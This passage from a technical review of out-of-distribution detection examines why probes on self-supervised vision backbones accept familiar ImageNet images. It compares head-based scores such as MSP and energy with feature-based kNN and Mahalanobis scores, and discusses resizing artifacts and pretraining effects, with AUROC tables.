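| ResNet-50, supervised | 93.6% | 97.5% | 80.0% |
| ResNet-50, BYOL | 87.0% | 94.8% | 72.5% |
| ResNet-50, SwAV | 83.1% | 92.1% | 71.7% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo v2 | 68.7% | 85.4% | 49.2% |
| ViT-S, supervised | 88.8% | 98.6% | 89.5% |
| ViT-S, iBOT | 86.5% | 95.8% | 55.5% |
| ViT-S, DINO | 84.0% | 94.7% | 56.6% |

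MoCo v2 remained weak, trailing the supervised ResNet by 25 points on Food-101 and 12 points on Caltech-101, compared with 8 and 3 points on blurred scene pictures. For the two self-supervised ViTs, however, the gap shrank from more than 30 points on CIFAR-100 to between two and five points. Image quality may be the reason, but the tasks also differ in their classes. Dishes have little in common with most of ImageNet-30, whereas an alligator could easily be mistaken for one of CIFAR-100's crocodiles. In either case, users whose ID images are ordinary photographs have little reason to expect the near-random detection that iBOT and DINO showed on CIFAR-100.

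Miyai and colleagues did not include a more direct test, which would be to shrink the ImageNet images to 32 × 32 pixels and enlarge them again. This would keep the images' classes but match their quality to that of the CIFAR images.

### Tests with newer backbones

No study published up to December 2026 appears to have repeated this comparison of familiar and unfamiliar images on newer backbones. A survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), listed detecting familiar OOD images as a separate task and described the 2023 results, but added no measurements. In their code repository's description, Miyai and colleagues promised to publish the code and data once the paper was accepted. Without these, others could still rebuild most of the test sets from the published class lists, but not ImageNet-20-O exactly, because its final selection involved removing images by hand.

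The nearest modern test, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), uses 655 OOD photographs from ImageNet's validation set that are mislabeled and show none of the 1,000 classes. One, labeled "electric ray", shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish. The ID images came from the same validation set, so a detector can't gain from a difference in source. Rozumnyi and colleagues trained linear probes for ImageNet's classes on frozen DINOv2 and DINOv3 backbones with 1.1 and 6.7 billion parameters, and compared the probes with six classifiers whose entire networks were trained on ImageNet. The table gives AUROC.

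| Score | DINOv2 probe | DINOv3 probe | Range of the six classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 75.7% | 75.3% | 71.7–75.5% |
| MaxLogit | 77.3% | 79.4% | 70.8–78.6% |
| Energy | 77.0% | 79.2% | 68.9–78.3% |
| ReAct | 77.1% | 79.3% | 54.5–76.2% |
| DICE | 45.3% | 64.8% | 45.6–66.0% |

The probes on self-supervised backbones were at no disadvantage here. Energy and MaxLogit performed better than MSP, whereas they had performed worse than MSP on MoCo v2. DICE was the weakest of these five scores on both probes, although it had the highest AUROC in the 2023 CIFAR-100 comparison, so its earlier success does not seem to carry over to other backbones and tasks.

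Unlike in the 2023 experiments, the ID images in this test are as familiar to the backbone as the OOD images. DINOv3's pretraining data included the ImageNet training set. The worst results in 2023 occurred when the OOD images were more familiar to the backbone than the blurred ID images. Rozumnyi and colleagues therefore show that a modern self-supervised probe can perform about as well as fully trained classifiers when the ID task comes from the pretraining domain, but not that it would do so with an unusual ID task. Their images are also hard for every method. At the threshold that kept 95% of ID images, MSP accepted 79% of the OOD images with DINOv2 and 80% with DINOv3. More than half of the OOD images show a close relative of their original ImageNet class, such as a different breed or species.

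Two papers suggest that familiarity can help. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) examined ImageNet-1K classifiers whose pretraining data included ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that also supplied one of the OOD test sets. MSP worked well for these classifiers, which the paper attributes to pretraining on diverse data that included similar examples. This agrees with the supervised results from 2023, but the classifiers were fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, so they are not linear probes on a frozen backbone. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared pretraining on ImageNet-1K with CLIP and DINOv2. DINOv2 did better than CLIP when the OOD classes were closely related to the ID classes, but it did poorly on certain categories. The paper suggests that this may be because those categories are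 rare in DINOv2's pretraining data.

Other recent studies use frozen backbones with CIFAR heads, but they don't separate familiar from unfamiliar images. Marković and colleagues obtained low error rates with DINOv3 and MSP for CIFAR-10, but only against other small images that had been enlarged. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 21 scores on 40 linear probes, trained on DINOv2 and CLIP for CIFAR-type tasks and a reduced version of ImageNet. It grouped the OOD sets by distance from the ID images, so its results show which scores are best at each distance but not whether the backbone's familiarity with an image matters. Scores that use the features, such as ViM and Mahalanobis++, were among the best, and the top score depended on both the backbone and the distance.

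## Why familiar images are accepted

Miyai and colleagues attribute their results to how pretraining arranges the familiar classes in feature space. Supervised pretraining gives all hotdog images the same label, so their features end up close together. In their account, such a tight cluster tends to stay outside the regions where the head is confident of an ID class. Self-supervised pretraining doesn't require the features of hotdog images to be close together, so they are scattered. Some fall inside an ID region, and the head accepts them with high confidence.

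The pretraining objectives are known, and histograms of the softmax probabilities show that self-supervised probes are overconfident on ImageNet photographs. There is less evidence for the step that connects the two, the arrangement of the features. Miyai and colleagues illustrate it only with a schematic drawing, because common plotting methods such as t-SNE and principal component analysis don't show the decision boundaries of a head on a frozen backbone. They did not measure how tightly the familiar classes cluster, or how linearly separable they are, on any backbone. The explanation is therefore a hypothesis, but simple calculations and other published results can test parts of it.

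### How scattered features raise the score

A softmax head assigns every feature vector to some class, so a vector counts as outside the in-distribution (ID) regions only when its score is below the threshold. For a two-class head with maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the score, the rejected region is a band around the boundary between the classes.

With the two-class head from the earlier example, whose rows are (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), scatter in the features can raise the MSP. If all hotdogs have features close to (1.75, 1.75, 4), both logits are close to 3.5 and the MSP is close to 0.5, the lowest possible value for two classes, so the detector rejects them. If half of the hotdogs are instead at (3, 0.5, 4) and the other half at (0.5, 3, 4), their average position is the same, but the logits are (6, 1) or (1, 6) and every hotdog has an MSP of 0.993.

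For MaxLogit and the energy score, this holds for any linear head. Both are convex functions of z, so Jensen's inequality applies:

E[S(z)] ≥ S(E[z])

MaxLogit and the energy score are convex, so the average score of a class is at least as high as the score of its average feature vector. In the example, scattering the hotdog features raises the average MaxLogit from 3.5 to 6 and the average energy score from 4.19 to 6.007. MSP is not convex everywhere, but it is lowest where all classes are equally probable, so spreading features out from such a point can only raise it.

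The calculation supports one step of the explanation only if the centre of the class lies where the head gives a low MSP. Hotdogs tightly clustered around (3, 0.5, 4) would all have an MSP of about 0.993. Tight clustering gives the images of a class similar scores, but it does not determine whether the detector accepts or rejects them.

Miyai and colleagues don't explain why supervised clusters should lie in the uncertain region. A plausible reason is that training on 1,000 classes also pushes different classes apart. In an idealised case, the class means have length one and are all at right angles to each other. The row for each class in a ten-class head might then be five times the difference between that class's mean and the average of the ten ID means. An ID image at its class mean has a logit of 4.5 for the correct class and −0.5 for the others, which gives an MSP of 0.94. A hotdog image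 at its own class mean has a logit of 0 for all ten classes and an MSP of 0.10.

Real features are less orderly, especially when the ID images are enlarged CIFAR images unlike anything in the pretraining data. Related classes are another exception. ImageNet's alligators probably lie close to CIFAR-100's crocodiles in any good backbone, so a tight alligator cluster could fall entirely inside the crocodile region. If the explanation is right, a supervised probe should accept nearly all or nearly none of the images in a familiar class, while a self-supervised probe should more often accept some and reject others. This would be easy to check, but Miyai and colleagues report only averages over all familiar classes.

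Supervised networks can also be confident about a whole OOD class. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet was so confident about pictures labelled "striped" in a texture dataset that all the logit-based scores performed close to chance on them. However, Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that these pictures often show zebras, which are an ImageNet class, so part of the confidence was justified.

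### Separable classes can still be scattered

Miyai and colleagues attribute the poor detection to low linear separability, but a more accurate explanation is that the class spreads widely along the directions that the ID head uses. A class can do this and still be easy to separate from other classes. In the example with scattered hotdogs, the third coordinate was always 4. Suppose there are also teapots, scattered in the same way along the first two axes but with a third coordinate of 1. A flat boundary at 2.5 on the third axis separates the two classes perfectly, but the ID head has no weight on that axis, so it still gives every hotdog and every teapot an MSP of 0.993.

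The most direct measure of linear separability would be the accuracy of a linear probe trained on the ImageNet classes, which Miyai and colleagues do not report for their backbones. Other work shows that self-supervised features can be highly separable. A DINO model reached 80.1% on ImageNet with a linear probe in 2021, close to the 80.4% that Bitterwolf and colleagues list for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels. That DINO model was larger than the ViT-S in the detection experiments, so the comparison is loose, but the result still makes low separability a less likely reason for DINO's near-random detection with CIFAR-100 as the ID task.

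Comparing ID tasks raises a stronger objection. A frozen backbone gives an ImageNet photograph the same features whichever head the user trains, so the familiar classes are equally separable in every task. But iBOT's gap to the supervised ViT on ImageNet-30 was 17.5 points with CIFAR-10 as the ID task and 2.3 points with Food-101. The two tests had 25 familiar classes in common, so the choice of classes can't explain much of this difference. The position of the familiar images relative to the ID classes must also matter, and image quality may too.

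Other results do fit the explanation. If labels create the tight clusters, supervised backbones should have an advantage only on classes they had labels for. SwAV and BYOL came close to the supervised ResNet on photographs that showed none of the ImageNet classes, although MoCo v2 did not.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* includes a similar comparison with ImageNet-1K as the ID task. The OOD images come from ImageNet-OOD, a subset of ImageNet-21K that excludes the 1,000 ID classes. Networks trained only on ImageNet-1K had no labels for these images. The table gives FPR95 with MSP as the score.

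| Architecture | Supervised | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| ViT-S/16 | 79.7% | 76.1% |

Neither kind of pretraining was consistently better, as the explanation predicts. However, this test differs importantly from the CIFAR experiments because the ID images were as familiar to the DINO backbones as ImageNet photographs can be.

### Information that the head discards

A competing explanation is that the head causes the problem. The features may distinguish familiar images from ID images quite well, but the head learns to use only the information that separates the ID classes from each other.

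*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* makes this argument about classifiers in general. A classifier for cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat if the picture happens to have the features that distinguish cats from dogs. In one of the paper's experiments, a small network trained only on CIFAR-10's automobiles and trucks was about as confident about dogs as about trucks. Its training did not require it to learn anything about dogs, so its features may not have contained the information needed to tell them from vehicles. A frozen backbone's features do contain the information needed to tell familiar images from ID images, since kNN separates the two almost perfectly in the earlier comparison of scores, even on MoCo v2.

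The kNN result also implies that the scattered familiar images must overlap with the ID images mostly in the few directions that affect the logits. If they were mixed in with the ID images throughout feature space, their nearest ID neighbours would be about as close as those of real ID images, and kNN would fail as well. A two-dimensional drawing cannot show this because it leaves out the roughly 2,000 directions of a ResNet-50's feature space that a CIFAR head ignores. Part of the distance between familiar and ID images in those directions may come from image quality, since the familiar images are sharper than the CIFAR images.

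DICE provides further evidence that the features don't fully explain the failure. It changes only the head's weights, so the familiar images stayed as scattered as before, yet it detected them nearly as well with SwAV as with the supervised ResNet. For SwAV, then, most of the failure came from how the score used the features. DICE still performed poorly with MoCo v2 and CIFAR-100, either because the remaining weights responded to familiar images or because the problem was in that backbone's features.

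But the rival explanation is also incomplete. With either kind of pretraining, a ten-class head is insensitive to almost all directions of ResNet-50's features. If that were the only cause of failure, head-based scores should fail about equally on both kinds of backbone. They don't, so the backbones must also differ in the directions that the head does use.

The two explanations are easier to combine if we split the feature vector into two parts:

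z = z_used + z_ignored

The part z_ignored lies in the head's null space, so only z_used affects the logits. Scatter in z_used can explain why a familiar image gets a high score, and why this happens more often on self-supervised backbones. The ignored part can explain why the logits do not reflect that the same image is far from every ID image. Measuring the spread of each familiar class separately in the two parts would test these explanations, and requires only the stored features and the trained head.

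### Scores below chance and the length of the features

Neither explanation accounts for AUROC values far below 50%, such as the energy score's AUROC on MoCo v2 with CIFAR-100 as the ID task. If some familiar images merely produced head outputs similar to those of ID images, AUROC would fall only towards 50%.

The length of the feature vectors could explain this. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, projected features onto two dimensions with an extra linear layer. They found that ID images had longer vectors than OOD images in both a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 used to classify bird species. They relate the effect to Thomas Dietterich and Alexander Guyer's 2022 proposal that networks detect a lack of familiarity. On this view, an unfamiliar image produces a weak response because it does not activate the features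 the network learned for its training images.

In a network trained on the ID classes, the familiar images are the ID images, so a strong response suggests that an image is ID. The CIFAR experiments instead use a frozen ImageNet backbone. The OOD images resemble its training data, while the enlarged ID images are blurred and unusual. If familiar images also produce stronger responses in this backbone, the OOD images will have longer vectors, and scores that increase with length will be higher for them.

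Length alone can't be the cause either, because the supervised backbone was just as familiar with ImageNet photographs, and the energy score worked well on it. The direction of the vector matters as well. Without the offset, a logit is

f_k = ‖w_k‖ · ‖z‖ · cos θ_k

where θ_k is the angle between the feature vector and the weights of class k. If a hotdog's vector is at right angles to every row of the head, all the logits stay at zero however long the vector is. If scatter has turned the vector towards one of the rows, a greater length makes that logit larger. Tight clusters in unused directions would therefore protect a supervised backbone, while on MoCo v2 scatter and length would reinforce each other. This would also explain why energy did better than MSP on the supervised ResNet but worse on MoCo v2.

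This combined explanation is speculative, because Miyai and colleagues do not report the lengths of the feature vectors. A simple first test would be to compare the lengths of ID and familiar OOD vectors on each backbone. A second test would be to scale all vectors to the same length before applying the head. If length causes the reversal, the AUROC of the energy score on MoCo v2 should then rise to at least 50%.

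The training recipe may matter here as much as the use of labels. Wang, Vaze and Han also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. Classification accuracy hardly changed, but average AUROC over six OOD sets fell from 94.5% to 83.5% for the energy score and from 93.4% to 87.8% for MSP. They suggest that blending labels lowers the largest feature values. The supervised ResNet-50 in Miyai and colleagues' study had been pretrained with this kind of augmentation. Since Mixup made detection worse on CIFAR-10, it is unlikely to explain the supervised backbone's advantage. But changing the recipe can shift AUROC by about ten points even when the network and classes stay the same.

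### Accuracy on the ID classes

Miyai and colleagues dispute Sagar Vaze's claim that good classifiers are also good detectors, and suggest that the two goals may conflict. Self-supervised features transfer well to new tasks. This transferability raises ID accuracy but may also leave familiar classes scattered.

Among the three self-supervised ResNets, those with higher ID accuracy also detected familiar images better. On all four ID tasks, BYOL had the highest ID accuracy and the highest AUROC on familiar images, followed by SwAV and then MoCo v2. With Food-101, for example, their accuracies were 73.7%, 73.0% and 68.3%. The four tasks are not independent tests, since they use the same three backbones. The pattern fails only when the comparison includes supervised backbones, which detected familiar images better than their ID accuracy would suggest, or the self-supervised ViTs.

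The exception is less surprising given that ID accuracy measures only how well the features separate the ID classes from each other. Pretraining labels can affect whether familiar OOD classes fall outside the regions of feature space occupied by the ID classes, and still have little effect on ID accuracy.

Vaze later helped narrow the original claim. With Wang and Han, he compared networks trained in four ways and averaged their detection results over several scores. Higher accuracy went with better OOD detection on small datasets but worse detection on large ones. A linear probe on CLIP fitted the trend, but zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP did not. Four training methods are weak evidence for a trend, and two of them added outlier images to the training data, which could affect detection and accuracy differently.

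*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* evaluated 54 ImageNet classifiers and found a nearly linear relationship between accuracy and the AUROC of MSP among the weak and moderately accurate ones. On ImageNet-OOD, AUROC varied more among networks above about 75% accuracy, and pretraining data made a larger difference. Bitterwolf and colleagues also found that MSP accepted fewer OOD images as accuracy rose, but the linear relationship disappeared when they used the best detector for each network. Accuracy seems to be a reasonable guide to how well MSP will work on similarly trained networks, but a poor one for choosing between kinds of pretraining.

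### Pretraining on the OOD classes

If scattered features are the problem, pretraining on the OOD classes should help when they are labelled, but might do harm when they are not. Two studies of ImageNet-1K classifiers examined labelled exposure, but the pretrained networks in these comparisons had been fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, so neither study tested linear probes on frozen backbones.

Some of the 54 networks in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* were pretrained on data that included ImageNet-21K, which contains the ImageNet-OOD classes with their labels. Their AUROC for MSP was much higher than that of other networks with almost the same ImageNet accuracy. However, ImageNet-21K also supplied many more images and classes overall. Isolating the effect of the overlap would require pretraining the same network again without the OOD classes, which the paper did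 not do.

Bitterwolf and colleagues checked which of the 64 OOD classes in their NINCO dataset also occur in ImageNet-21K and found that 55 do. If pretraining helps because it includes the OOD classes, it should help more with these 55 than with the other nine. They saw no substantial difference, but advised caution because the groups differ in size and difficulty.

The values published by Bitterwolf and colleagues show a more uneven pattern when matched networks are compared. Seven networks appear both with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining. The table shows the average reduction in FPR95 from pretraining across these seven pairs, in percentage points. Bitterwolf and colleagues did not calculate these averages.

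| Score | 9 classes not in ImageNet-21K | 55 classes in ImageNet-21K |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 7.1 | 13.9 |
| MaxLogit | 13.2 | 23.2 |
| Energy | 15.9 | 31.4 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 13.9 | 13.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 21.2 | 13.5 |

For the three head-based scores, pretraining helped nearly twice as much on the overlapping classes as on the others. With MSP and energy, the benefit was larger for the overlapping classes in all seven pairs. With the Mahalanobis distance, it was smaller in six of the seven. Every comparison uses the same nine classes, so a few unusual ones could produce the whole effect, and agreement between the pairs is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, the head-based results fit the idea that labels move familiar classes away from the confident regions of the head. They also agree with the jump in MSP's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD. The Mahalanobis result has no obvious explanation.

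Another comparison in the same data comes closer to separating the effect of labels from that of exposure. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested two versions of each of two CLIP image encoders. One version was fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K directly after CLIP pretraining. The other was first trained with labels on ImageNet-12K, a subset of ImageNet-21K. CLIP had probably already seen most of the NINCO classes, with captions but without fixed labels. The additional training raised ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, but it lowered the average FPR95 of MSP from 61.9% to 50.2% for one encoder and from 64.9% to 48.8% for the other. The FPR95 of the Mahalanobis distance barely changed for the first encoder (52.7% to 52.6%) and rose for the second (55.7% to 57.7%). Labels again helped the head-based score, but not only on overlapping classes. For one encoder, MSP improved by about 12 points on both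 overlapping and non-overlapping classes.

There is less evidence on exposure without labels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* lists error rates for 14 networks, and the largest DINOv2 model accepted the fewest ImageNet-OOD images with MSP, at 56.2%. Its very large self-supervised training set probably covered many of the ImageNet-OOD classes. A self-supervised backbone can therefore do better than supervised ImageNet-1K networks on classes it has likely seen without labels. But DINOv2 is also much larger than most of the other networks, and ImageNet, the ID task here, is just as familiar to it.

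Even pretraining on labelled images of a class does not guarantee that a detector will reject that class. NINCO includes the Galápagos fur seal. ImageNet-21K has a "fur seal" class, but ImageNet-1K has only the similar "sea lion". Bitterwolf and colleagues found that a ViT classifier for ImageNet-21K recognised the animal as a fur seal in 92% of the pictures and mistook it for a sea lion in 6%. Yet their best detector on average, which combined the Mahalanobis distance with a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, accepted 98% of the pictures as ID.

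The two results come from networks with different final training, so they have more than one possible explanation. Fine-tuning may have removed the difference between fur seals and sea lions, since classifying ImageNet-1K does not require it. Or the difference may have survived in a few directions but been too small to affect a distance that adds up deviations over all of them. A classifier can learn those directions from labelled fur seals, but a detector fitted only to ID images has no information about which ones they are. A Mahalanobis score on the frozen ImageNet-21K backbone would help decide between these explanations. If it also accepted nearly all the fur seals, fine-tuning could not be the main cause.

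## Feature-based detection of familiar images

Detectors that use head-based scores often accept familiar images, even though the frozen features separate these images well from the in-distribution (ID) images. Miyai and colleagues therefore propose applying the k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) score directly to the features of the unmodified backbone and using the head only to classify the images that the detector accepts.

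Self-supervised training that pushes different images apart could help detectors that ignore the head. It may scatter hotdogs across the head's regions, but it should also leave few ID images close to any particular hotdog.

Xiao, Yan and Amit (2021), in *Do We Really Need to Learn Representations from In-domain Data*, had already detected outliers using frozen ImageNet features without a head, mainly to avoid training a separate network for each detection task. Miyai and colleagues added a direct comparison with head-based scores on the same backbones.

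### Results with nearest neighbours

Each table cell gives the AUROC for the maximum softmax probability (MSP), then the AUROC for kNN. The familiar images come from ImageNet-30, or from ImageNet-20-O when Caltech-101 is the ID task.

| Backbone | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Food-101 | Caltech-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | 95.8% → 100.0% | 80.0% → 100.0% | 93.6% → 99.9% | 97.5% → 97.9% |
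| ResNet-50, MoCo v2 | 69.4% → 100.0% | 49.2% → 100.0% | 68.7% → 99.8% | 85.4% → 96.4% |
| ViT-S, supervised | 98.2% → 100.0% | 89.5% → 100.0% | 88.8% → 99.8% | 98.6% → 98.6% |
| ViT-S, DINO | 80.0% → 100.0% | 56.6% → 100.0% | 84.0% → 99.9% | 94.7% → 97.9% |
| CLIP | 61.1% → 98.9% | 68.0% → 100.0% | not tested | 86.4% → 90.4% |

Miyai and colleagues report 45 comparisons of kNN and MSP, and kNN did better in 44 of them. The exception was the supervised ViT on Caltech-101, where the two scores differed by 0.05 points. The backbones that did worst with MSP gained the most from switching to kNN, and the differences between pretraining methods almost disappeared on the two CIFAR tasks.

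### A perfect score on clocks

The CIFAR-100 results are better than a detector of unknown classes should achieve. The familiar images in that test include digital clocks, but "clock" is also an ID class, so a detector that judged images by their content should accept some of them. kNN's AUROC rounds to 100.00%, so it is at least 99.995%. If the 13 familiar classes had equal numbers of images, the AUROC for the clocks alone was at least 99.9%. kNN therefore ranked almost every clock photograph as less in-distribution than almost every CIFAR image.

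Image quality is a more likely reason than the clocks themselves, though digital clocks may look different from most of CIFAR-100's clocks. Enlarging a CIFAR picture from 32 to 224 pixels stretches it sevenfold. With linear interpolation, a difference of Δ between two neighbouring pixels becomes seven steps of Δ/7, so the squared difference between neighbours falls to 1/49 of its original value. The familiar photographs have real detail at that scale, so a score can separate the two groups by sharpness alone.

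Such a score doesn't even need a neural network. *CSI* (2020) adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, which gives the total variation TV(x), and compares the sum with its average over the M training images:

s(x) = |TV(x) − (1/M) Σ_m TV(x_m)|

A high score means that an image is OOD. With CIFAR-10 as the ID task, this score reached an AUROC of 95.7% on a common version of the LSUN scene pictures and 90.5% on a similar version of ImageNet. Both versions contained artificial noise from a faulty resizing operation. On correctly resized images, AUROC fell to 44.1% for LSUN and 52.8% for ImageNet. Miyai and colleagues used the faulty LSUN version as one of their unfamiliar sets, so their results on that set may also be too high.

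### Evidence on resizing

Other studies had found similar problems. *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) reported that shrinking OOD images with linear interpolation creates jagged patterns that make the images easy to detect, and used a more careful method instead. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) treated the choice of interpolation as a separate test condition.

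The clearest measurement comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (2024). Its detector, DiffPath, scores 64 × 64 images with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures. One test used CIFAR-10 as the ID data and celebrity faces from CelebA as the OOD data. Enlarging the CIFAR-10 pictures and shrinking the faces to 64 × 64 gave an AUROC of 99.9%. When the paper first reduced the faces to 32 × 32 and then enlarged both sets identically, AUROC fell to 50.2%, which is chance. The same correction lowered AUROC for textures from 99.9% to 84.1%. The CIFAR-10 pictures only doubled in width here, so the sevenfold enlargement in Miyai and colleagues' tests should leave a much stronger signal.

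Later studies, including *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) and work by Barkley and colleagues, also equalise resolution before comparing datasets.

DiffPath works from pixels, and a backbone's final features might contain less information about image quality. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested this on 47 frozen backbones. They resized each ImageNet picture by one of three amounts and trained a linear classifier to predict the amount from the features. Image-text backbones such as CLIP could exceed 80% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Self-supervised backbones generally had the lowest accuracy, perhaps because their training involves cropping images and altering colours.

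Ramos and colleagues also classified images by their nearest neighbours. For each test image, they processed the training images of other classes in the same way as the test image, and those of its own class differently. Accuracy fell for several kinds of processing, including resizing, because the nearest neighbours were more often from the wrong class. In the CIFAR tests on familiar images, image quality completely separates ID from OOD images, which makes this shortcut even easier to use. Self-supervised backbones are relatively insensitive to processing, but that offers little protection here, because Ramos and colleagues studied changes that people often cannot see, and a sevenfold enlargement is obvious.

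One could test how much kNN relies on sharpness by scoring the photographs of airliners, ambulances and schooners that Miyai and colleagues left out of the familiar set for CIFAR-10. kNN should accept these sharp photographs if it recognises their classes and reject them if it responds to blur. Miyai and colleagues did not report this test. If kNN does reject these photographs, it would reject ordinary images of ships that a probe trained on CIFAR-10 would classify correctly, as well as images of hotdogs.

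### Familiar classes at equal resolution

Xiao and colleagues tested ImageNet photographs reduced to CIFAR's resolution, which is close to the comparison that Miyai and colleagues left out. The reduced images came from *CSI*, which built a corrected set of 10,000 images from the 26 classes that Miyai and colleagues later used with CIFAR-10. *CSI* took these images from ImageNet-30's training images, so an ImageNet backbone had probably processed the originals during pretraining.

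Xiao and colleagues used two frozen ResNet-50s, one pretrained on ImageNet's labels and one with SimCLRv2, a contrastive method related to MoCo v2. They grouped the CIFAR-10 features into clusters without labels and used the Mahalanobis distance to the closest cluster as the score. These are the AUROC values:

| OOD images, all at 32 × 32 | SimCLRv2 | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 26 classes, resized correctly | 91.8% | 76.8% |
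| ImageNet, resized with artificial noise | 98.6% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.7% | 70.4% |
| House numbers | 98.3% | 86.3% |

Neither backbone came near 100% on the correctly resized ImageNet pictures. In Miyai and colleagues' test with sharp photographs from the same classes, the Mahalanobis distance reached 100.0% on all four ResNets. The gap is large for the supervised backbone, at 23 points, but it is only a rough estimate of the effect of sharpness because the networks and the exact scores also differ.

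The order of the backbones is also the opposite of their order with MSP, a head-based score, with the self-supervised backbone 15 points better on the familiar classes. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a classifier's features mainly keep information related to ImageNet's labels, which may not help detect outliers for another task. If so, a user who ignores the head has reason to prefer a self-supervised backbone.

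Detection can be near-perfect without relying on sharpness when the content differs enough. Barkley and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 images and CelebA faces the same resolution, and a label-free Mahalanobis distance on DINO features still had an AUROC of 99.8%. DiffPath had performed at chance on the same pair of datasets. The backbone's features evidently distinguish faces from vehicles and animals, and kNN's results on familiar images probably depend on both this kind of information and sharpness.

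Shrinking the photographs also makes them look less like the pretraining data and therefore less familiar. With CIFAR as the ID task, no test can both equalise image quality and keep the OOD images fully familiar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Class Labels* (2021) avoided the issue by matching its datasets by resolution and leaving ImageNet out of its CIFAR-10 tests, because the backbone had been trained on ImageNet.

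### Sharp images on both sides

Food-101 and Caltech-101 give better evidence for the remedy because ID tasks with ordinary photographs avoid this difficulty. On Food-101, kNN had an AUROC of at least 99.8% with every backbone. But this is an easy test for a method based on distance in feature space, because most of the familiar classes have little in common with dishes.

ImageNet-30 includes strawberries, which are a harder case because Food-101 has strawberry shortcake. They make up about one in 29 of the familiar images in this test. Even if they caused all of MoCo v2's remaining errors, the AUROC for strawberries alone would be about 93%. kNN can therefore reject most images of a familiar class fairly close to the ID task, without help from blur.

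The improvement was smaller on Caltech-101, which contains everyday objects, as does ImageNet-20-O. For MoCo v2, kNN still removed three quarters of the ranking errors, raising AUROC from 85.4% to 96.4%. For the supervised ResNet, the 0.4-point improvement is about as large as the sampling error. CLIP reached only 90.4% with kNN, compared with 98.9% or more on the CIFAR tasks, where sharpness could help.

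Even Caltech-101 may offer shortcuts. Its pictures usually show one centred object, often on a plain background, and datasets can also differ in ways people don't notice. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) shrank web images to 224 × 224, enlarged them to their original size and kept only the difference between the result and the original. A network trained on these differences identified the source dataset 88.5% of the time, compared with 84.2% for the same network trained on the full images. That network learned to find such traces. kNN involves no training, but it can't ignore them if its distance weighs all directions of feature space equally.

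kNN's advantage over MSP also depends on the backbone. In *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025), which used a 200-class subset of ImageNet as the ID task, CLIP scored 68.4% with kNN and 75.6% with MSP on near OOD data. With DINOv2, kNN was slightly better. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* also found that kNN on unmodified DINOv2 features clearly outperformed the other pretrained models it tried, including CLIP.

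### The price on CIFAR-100 images

A deployed detector has to reject unfamiliar images too. Miyai and colleagues compared 12 scores on a CIFAR-10 task, using ImageNet-30 as the familiar OOD set and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar one. CIFAR-100 images have the same resolution as the ID images, so a detector can't use sharpness to tell them apart. The table shows the lowest and highest AUROC over the four ResNet-50 backbones, and the average over all eight results.

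| Score | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-30 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.8–88.3% | 69.4–95.8% | 84.6% |
| Energy | 85.6–90.5% | 62.2–98.9% | 86.4% |
| ODIN | 87.0–91.2% | 87.0–99.4% | 92.5% |
| kNN | 77.0–83.8% | 100.0% | 90.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 72.8–76.6% | 100.0% | 86.9% |
| Residual | 73.0–76.4% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| ViM | 89.6–90.8% | 100.0% | 95.1% |

On CIFAR-100, every purely feature-based score did worse than MSP with every backbone. kNN trailed the energy score by six to nine points, and the Mahalanobis and residual scores trailed by even more. Despite perfect results on the familiar images, the overall averages of these last two scores are only about two points above MSP's.

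Miyai and colleagues suggest that the backbone may lack information about unfamiliar images. That cannot be the whole reason, because the energy score depends on the same features and did much better. The features contain useful information about how CIFAR-10 differs from CIFAR-100, and the head puts more weight on it. The head learns from labelled training images which directions distinguish a cat from a dog, and those directions probably also help to distinguish a cat from a leopard. kNN weights all 2,048 directions equally, and most of them may vary for unrelated reasons.

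CIFAR-100 is also semantically close to CIFAR-10, so the test doesn't show whether unfamiliarity or closeness causes the low scores. House numbers are unfamiliar to an ImageNet backbone but far from CIFAR-10 in meaning. Xiao and colleagues detected them far more easily than CIFAR-100 images, which suggests that closeness is the cause. But Barkley and colleagues found the reverse with their label-free distance on DINO, which scored 76.1% on house numbers and 89.5% on CIFAR-100, so closeness isn't a complete explanation either.

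Janiak and colleagues found the relative Mahalanobis distance most helpful on backbones without ImageNet fine-tuning. It might reduce the loss, but Miyai and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

### Why ViM does best on both

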